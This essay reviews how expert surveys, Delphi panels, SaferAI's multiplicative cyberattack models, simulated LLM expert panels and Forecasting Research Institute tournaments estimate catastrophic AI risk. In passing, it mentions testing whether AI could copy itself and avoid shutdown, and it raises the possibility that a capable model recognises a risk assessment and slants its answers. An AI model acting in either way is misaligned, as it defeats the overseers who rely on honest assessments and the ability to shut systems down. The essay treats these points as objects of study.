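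Average severity fell by similar amounts for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. It seems more likely that many experts applied a standard discount than that ordinary policy helps about equally with everything from toxic content to bioweapons. One expert noticed a drop of about five percentage points and asked how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

Saeri and colleagues note that the probability of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, which had more room to fall. In relative terms, the mitigations cut the probability by 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, 39% for power centralization, and 58% for competitive dynamics. One expert's comment suggests a possible reason for the larger cut for competitive dynamics. The expert thought a little coordination would be enough to slow the race, for example if developers formed a mutual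 insurance company and policed each other through it, but was less sure this would work between countries.

### What the written reasons add

The supplement prints three to five comments for most risks. For misalignment, one expert expected AI systems by 2030 to complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought that a misaligned system could then carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit, to cause smaller but still damaging failures. Averaging their ratings would blend two different forecasts. If AI systems can complete 40-hour tasks well before 2030, the first expert's estimate will need review.

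Reasons also let readers check the facts behind a rating. One expert wrote that opaque AI had already caused deaths, and cited crashes of Boeing aircraft. But the software that contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes was a conventional flight-control program, so those deaths are poor evidence about AI. Another expert gave lack of transparency a low rating because its harms would show up under other risks. From the ratings alone, readers would think the experts disagreed about how dangerous opaque systems are, when the disagreement is partly about which risk the harms should be counted under.

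Some comments bear on the old dispute about conformity. One expert seems to have learned from the other comments. After reading them, this expert raised the rating for schools' vulnerability to failures among interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly", and explained how tutoring and grading tools could leak student records or repeat each other's errors. Other experts explicitly kept their ratings despite the group's disagreement. But the researchers selected the excerpts, partly for clarity, so the excerpts can't show how typical such reasoning was. The size of the changes in severity ratings between rounds would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report it.

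### AI welfare, the harm that did not fit

One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", is missing from the main figures. It concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as suffering. The 48 experts with relevant knowledge could rate it, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the researchers told them to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of the risk's importance. The list of groups that could be vulnerable also left out AI systems.

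*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which the study cites, describes two opposite mistakes. People could harm AI systems that matter morally, or they could care for systems that don't. The survey's definition didn't specify which mistake to rate, and the comments address both.

One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming so far. A chance that small rounds to zero on a 100-point scale. A second expert thought that current systems almost certainly have no welfare to protect, and worried that people who believe otherwise will make bad decisions. This expert considered catastrophic decisions reasonably likely in the 2030s, which is mostly after the survey's five-year period. Either view could produce a low rating, as could a belief that the whole subject is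 silly. A third expert listed the neglect of AI welfare among their three greatest concerns.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the figures, put the ratings in the supplement, and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. That is better than printing an unreliable number alongside those for the other 23 risks. But they also claim that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, which relies on the AI welfare rating. If that rating is too unclear to plot, the claim should cover only 23 risks.

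A future survey could split the risk into two questions, one about harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems are sentient and one about harm to AI systems. Experts could rate the first on the existing scale. The second would need a new column, and experts would first have to agree on what counts as "severe" harm to an AI system. Until they do, a written entry with their reasons would be more useful than a rating. New evidence about whether AI systems can suffer would be a clear reason to review that entry.

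## SaferAI's cyberattack models: eliciting the parts of a risk

The MIT experts had to judge each risk as a whole. Someone rating "weapons and cyberattacks" had to imagine who would attack, how often, how successfully and with how much damage, and then express all of that by dividing up 100 points. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, asks experts about these parts separately and calculates the total from their answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

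### Multiplying the parts

For each kind of attack, the expected damage is the product of four factors:

$$\text{damage per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 40 successes and $8 million of damage a year. SaferAI calls this the baseline, the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. Now suppose AI raises the figures to 30 groups, 80 attempts per group, a 6% success rate and $250,000 per success. The damage rises to $36 million a year, 4.5 times the baseline, although no single factor grew by more than 60%.

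SaferAI also calculates how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, it compares the logarithms of their growth. In this example, the extra attempts account for 31% of the increase, the extra groups and the higher chance of success for 27% each, and the costlier damage for 15%.

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps. Three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 20% give an overall chance of 4%. An attacker who manages the first step will probably do better than average at the second, so the organisers ask experts to estimate the chance of each step assuming that the previous one has succeeded.

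Splitting a risk into steps gives experts less to keep in mind at once and shows which steps hold attackers back. But in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that it can also make estimates worse. An expert judging a large step can draw on a general sense of how often attackers manage it by any route, whereas a model that lists the routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different routes for the same narrow step, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that could never happen. SaferAI therefore stops splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate a step. Analysts can add a "leak" term to such models to allow for routes that nobody thought of. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, which probably biases its estimates slightly downward.

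### From single numbers to ranges

The baseline factors are all uncertain. Suppose each has a 90% range from half the figure above to double it: 10 to 40 groups, 25 to 100 attempts, a 2% to 8% chance of success, and $100,000 to $400,000 of damage. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $0.5 million, and multiplying the four highest gives $128 million. If the factors are independent, this is far too wide to be a 90% range for the product, because all four will rarely be extreme in the same direction.

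Monte Carlo sampling gives a better range. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the four values, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 14 groups, 70 attempts, 3% and $260,000, which gives $7.6 million. Another might be 31 groups, 45 attempts, 6% and $310,000, which gives $25.9 million. If each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results will fall between $2 million and $32 million. The median is still $8 million, but a few very high results raise the mean to $11.4 million.

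Assuming independence has a large effect. If all four factors rose and fell together, the 90% range would go back to $0.5 million to $128 million, and the mean would be $33 million. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume independence and can rarely justify it, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others. But without that assumption, experts would also have to estimate how the factors are related, and a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be. SaferAI deals with part of the problem by asking for every estimate at a stated level of AI ability. It doesn't model other links, such as the one between how easy attacks are and how many attackers there are, though easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

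The final range describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage and leaves out how much the damage varies from year to year. Someone who is 95% sure that the average is below $32 million can still expect some years to be much worse. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling rare, extremely costly attacks separately.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts first study the material and answer alone. They then meet to discuss their answers and reasoning. In SaferAI's study, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) led this discussion. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine the final estimates.

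Each question has four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

For the number of criminal groups, an expert might give a lower limit of 12, an upper limit of 50, a most likely value of 20, and 80% confidence that the true number is between the limits. The analyst then fits a curve that peaks at 20 and has 80% of its area between 12 and 50. Experts choose their own limits and then say how much they trust them, instead of all being asked for a 90% range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence.

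The experts also needed a way to describe AI systems that don't exist yet, so SaferAI defined levels of ability using tasks from two collections of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. It picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. One question, for example, was how many groups would carry out this kind of attack if a given task were the hardest that their AI could reliably solve. The ransomware model has ten factors, so five levels of ability could mean 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate takes four numbers, which makes 200 numbers plus written reasons, and the experts had to do all of this twice. To reduce the work, SaferAI left out any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

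Even so, the process was slow and expensive. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Covering a single model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a 25% chance of success can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers also suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at all five levels.

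In the cyberattack study, Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, though this doesn't show who was right.

### Combining experts who disagree

The simplest way to combine the nine experts' answers, averaging them for each factor and then multiplying the averages, can give a result that none of the experts believes. Suppose each attacker makes ten attempts a year. One expert expects 100 attackers with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and another expects 10 attackers with a 10% chance. Both therefore expect 10 successful attacks a year. The averages are 55 attackers and 5.5%, which give about 30 successful attacks a year.

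SaferAI avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together. For each Monte Carlo draw, the computer picks one of the nine experts at random, samples every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. In the example, every draw gives 10 successful attacks. If two experts expect very different totals, the combined distribution has two peaks, and neither expert has to compromise.

This amounts to a linear pool of the experts' final distributions with equal weights. In the ransomware results, at least three-quarters of the draws were below the mean damage.

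### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security specialists with different backgrounds. These simulated experts gave only one round of estimates because a second round had barely changed them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI also had the simulated experts estimate the ransomware model, to compare them with the nine humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these quantities, halving the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage cuts the total to an eighth. In some comparisons, the humans' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

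The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for very capable AI. The humans became less certain as the questions moved further from existing systems, which seems right, but the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

Narrow ranges can lower the estimated damage as well as understate the uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lowest value $a$, its most likely value $m$ and its highest value $b$:

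$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers runs from 10 to 60 and peaks at 20, so its mean is 25. A simulated expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 21, with a range of only 18 to 24. The mean falls to 21. If the same proportional changes happened to all four factors, the estimated damage would halve even though every best guess had gone up by 5%.

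With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two, which covered espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think the risk fell in those two partly because of the narrow ranges and partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder these attackers.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, because the field is young and the method has too many limitations. The baseline data are patchy, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The models also assume that defenders don't respond to AI, and no data connect success at a hacking test with real attacks. SaferAI still considers the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. That seems reasonable for the ransomware model that the humans estimated,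 but it is harder to defend for the other eight if the width of a range can decide whether a risk appears to rise or fall.

### Testing the simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyberattack study.) They first used questions with known answers. For each of three hacking benchmarks, they hid one AI system's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the models did much worse when asked to recall Cybench scores without seeing the other results.

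The panellists' ranges were less reliable and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. As with the test questions in the supply-chain study, skill at estimating a missing benchmark score may not carry over to estimating the number of criminals. On one benchmark, the error was largest when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, and most questions in risk models of future AI are about systems like that.

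Lorenz and Fritz then gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to panels of five simulated experts. The panels' probabilities were again close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities weren't. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI, and the last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
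| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

So one model was somewhat below the human experts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been in SaferAI's study, and another was 13 times above them. Switching from one language model to another can therefore change the estimate more than replacing the human experts with a model. Giving a model different personas changes it much less, so five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel. Two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing the group's feedback. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the feedback and 4.4 after it.

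Agreement with humans is a weak test because humans disagree with each other. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels answered the same questions about AI and malicious software, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel and therefore much further from the other.

One disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom over all successful attacks. Taken literally, that average includes victims who pay nothing, so without AI it is about $165,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from that figure, while the humans started from $550,000, the intended figure. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within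 6% of $550,000.

Simulated panels can evidently conform to a shared mistake too. The only Claude panellist that interpreted the original question as intended first estimated $575,000, then lowered this to $275,000 in the second round after seeing the others' much lower estimates.

Because Lorenz and Fritz had a record of the reasoning, they could find the cause and run the study again. Each run of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude. An organiser can therefore test a question's wording on a simulated panel before paying human experts to answer it, or repeat an assessment whenever new evidence appears. These seem better uses of simulated experts than replacing the humans. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it is circular to have AI systems estimate the risks of AI systems. A more capable system might recognise that it is taking part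 in a risk assessment and slant its answers.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

Even with good experts, many narrow estimates may be no better than one broad judgement. In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, a critic suggested instead showing experts an AI system, telling them everything it can do, and asking how much damage it will cause in a year.

The critic mainly argued that the multiplication leaves out effects that could completely change the answer. If AI makes attacks more profitable, far more criminals may join in. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. AI could also reduce the damage by helping defenders find their own weaknesses before attackers do. An expert can take all this into account when estimating the total, but not when estimating a single step. The critic considered reactors different because estimates of their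 risk depend much more on the model.

The critic also distrusted the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every part of a risk but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine. The organiser has already decided that by choosing a model, so the results don't show the disagreement.

SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that the extra disagreement a broad question seems to reveal may not be real, because two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks. Narrow questions make it easier to get them to consider the same attack. The team also cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a question improved people's estimates, though it accepted that this might not apply to cyberattacks. A single total also can't show where the risk comes from, which defenders need to know.

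The team conceded that it didn't know whether more accurate narrow estimates still give a more accurate result once the model combines them. It would like to ask both narrow and broad questions and check the model against the broad answers, but has lacked the time and money. Until someone does this, the critic seems to have the better argument about the total, because the missing effects could easily outweigh the errors in any one step. The split model is still more useful for choosing which step to defend. An organiser could also show the experts the model's total at the end and ask what they would change and why.

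### Bands and written assumptions

A different approach covers more risks with less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that without historical data, assessors should place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, and that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

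SaferAI started with hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and kept nine. It favoured attacks that have been common in the past, so it could easily have left out a new kind of attack. Wisakanto and colleagues instead have assessors work through a long list covering an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors imagine each item at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider both the harm a system could cause by being bad at its task and the harm it could cause by being very good at a harmful one.

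At each step the assessor writes down the evidence, the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. This record is probably more valuable than the bands. If an assessment assumes that a system has no internet access and the developer later connects it, readers can see from the record which estimates no longer hold.

Multiplying bands can make them very wide. The framework estimates the likelihood of harm from misuse by multiplying the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts these at 10–100%, 1–10% and 0.1–1%, the product could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. A band that wide may reflect what the assessor knows, but it often can't be used to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

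### Checking a model of events that have not happened

SaferAI had not compared its models with real incident data when it published them, but it did test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures. It secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and the cybersecurity expert who reviewed the model objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and used baseline figures for which some evidence exists.

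Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report did not agree on what would count as adequate validation. Flood models can be checked against flood records, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Some participants suggested checking whether a model is at least consistent. If its output hardly changes when one input changes a lot, an error in that input matters less. This check doesn't help much with SaferAI's four main factors, because they are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result.

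Another suggestion was to build several models with different structures and compare them. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for many decisions. But models built by people with the same blind spot will agree for the wrong reason, as the XMRV panel did.

How much checking a model needs also depends on its purpose. Many participants regarded current models as lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable, which is what a developer would want to demonstrate before releasing a system.

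The most direct test is to publish predictions that could turn out wrong. SaferAI hopes to do this before experiments that compare how well people carry out hacking tasks with and without AI. Murray and colleagues also point to one of the ransomware models, which predicts a large increase in attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. They expect the increase to be big enough for security companies to notice. It may be hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI, because criminals and defenders will also be changing their methods. But if AI reaches that level and attacks per group stay flat, SaferAI should reconsider the estimate.

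## Forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, has been collecting falsifiable predictions about AI. It asks people about the next few years and about catastrophes as late as 2100, hoping that the answers it can check will help it judge the ones it can't. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind this work, called for tournaments that hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while testing new ways to advance long-term debates.

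### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then discussed them in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

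FRI rewarded participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward anyone, so on the distant questions it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encouraged them to study each other's arguments, but also to guess the consensus.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about AI in the short term, but months of discussion did little to narrow their disagreement about extinction. Some readers suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that even a smart person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

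### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tested this suspicion in April and May 2023 by giving a smaller group much more time on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts, whom they found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Because they chose people who disagreed strongly, the two groups' medians don't show what experts in general believe.

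Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They read background material and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

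Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

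A crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks it 80% likely that testers will find a particular dangerous ability. The expert would move to 28% if they find it and 13% if they don't, which averages out to 25% when weighted by those odds. A sceptic at 0.1% thinks the finding only 20% likely, and would move to 0.3% if testers find the ability and 0.05% if they don't. The gap between the two would shrink from about 25 percentage points to 13 if testers find nothing, and grow to about 28 if they find the ability. Someone who thought both results equally likely would expect a gap of about 20 points. If the expert and the sceptic agreed on how likely the finding was, anyone using that probability could not expect the gap to shrink, because each person's possible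 future estimates have to average out to the present one.

For the median pair of participants, the METR question would cut the expected gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

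These dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. A forecasting question for 2030 cannot settle either starting point. Participants also found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that they relied partly on people they trusted.

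The sceptics' estimates depended heavily on the definition of catastrophe. When FRI asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%.

Pooling doesn't resolve a split like this one. The simple average of the two final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

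### Checking the short-run forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

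| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This counts in the experts' favour, but the four questions all depend on the pace of AI, so they are weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. Experts on climate technology overestimated progress in their own field by more than the superforecasters did. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast change in their own subject, and in AI they happened to be closer to the truth.

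Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not above that of the trend rule.

FRI found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose views on extinction to trust, but a policymaker can't use the results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability of this at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

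### A standing panel

A tournament records opinion at one moment, which is a problem when the subject changes as fast as AI. FRI has since set up LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy that it surveys every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the questions, such as what share of US electricity AI will use in 2030 (the median expert said 7%), will eventually have known answers.

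In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's overall answers, and FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

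| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel thinks the speed of AI progress matters a lot. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. If the panel is underestimating AI progress, as the tournament's forecasters did, its answers imply that the 0.3% estimate is too low.

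### Why the MIT figures are so much higher

The experts in the MIT Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone. That is about 70 times LEAP's figure for all AI-caused catastrophes by the end of 2030. The two studies defined catastrophe differently, surveyed different people and used different methods to combine the answers.

The definition of catastrophe probably matters most. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, while the MIT scale required a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or some comparable harm. LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, in the same range as the MIT figures.

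| | MIT study | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, smaller event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | 10% of humanity | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
| Who answered | Specialists in each risk | Mixed panel | Mixed panel |
| Combined by | Mean | Median | Median |
| Result | 21.5% by 2030 (highest of 24 risks) | 0.3% by 2030 | About 16% by 2031 |

The same panel's estimate therefore changed by a factor of about 50 when the event changed. The event doesn't exactly match MIT's, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, but the financial threshold is the same. Saeri and colleagues warn that their looser definition makes their figures hard to compare with those from tournaments.

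The MIT figures are also higher because they are means and LEAP's are medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a survey of 1,321 AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so choosing the mean over the median can triple the result. The MIT data are public, so anyone could calculate the medians.

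The panels also differ in membership. The MIT study asked specialists about their own fields, while LEAP's panel is more mixed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered an early survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The tournament's eightfold gap on extinction shows how much membership can matter. It seems to matter less for milder harms, as LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance and the experts gave it 62%.

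Finally, the 21.5% estimate is for a scenario in which nobody takes new measures against AI risks (with mitigations it was 12%), whereas LEAP's 0.3% estimate includes the effect of whatever people will do.

Multiplied together, a factor of 50 for the definition, 3 for the pooling rule and 8 for the panel would produce a 1,200-fold gap. The actual gap is 70-fold, so at least one of these effects must be smaller here. FRI or MIT could separate them by asking one panel both questions and publishing both the mean and the median. Until then, it would be wrong to cite the two studies as evidence that experts disagree 70-fold about the same event.

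### A forecast that was out of date on publication

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%. The experts also estimated the chance if AI reached certain abilities, and their median rose to 1.5% if it matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

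A single expert can consistently give both numbers only if they think the ability has at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected it to arrive after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a top team by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

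The condition had been met by the time FRI published the study, so by the experts' own reasoning the relevant figure was 1.5%. A reader who remembered only the 0.3% would have relied on a forecast whose main assumption had already failed. A review trigger would have caught this, since the study named the test and the score that mattered.

It's less clear that 1.5% was right. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, which FRI began after August 2025. By then o3 had met the condition, but the median chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The respondents were different and so, slightly, was the question, but the result suggests that a forecast like "if AI can do this, the risk will be five times higher" may not predict what experts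 will think once AI can do it. Perhaps people who imagine a future ability also imagine other changes in the world.

Respondents to the same survey predicted the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, with or without help from language models. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it to complete all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, or about four and five people respectively. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without, and the superforecasters' were the closest, at 16% and 8%.

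After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change seems about the right size, because the trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit from AI and tested mid-2025 models that developers have since surpassed. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, so they should revisit the estimate after any new trial.

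The first study also includes conditional forecasts, which are more useful for choosing a policy than its headline probability. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

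### Forecasts by language models

Human panels are slow to review their answers. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), in which language models make new forecasts every week. FRI uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. FRI then publishes each model's forecasts and their unweighted median.

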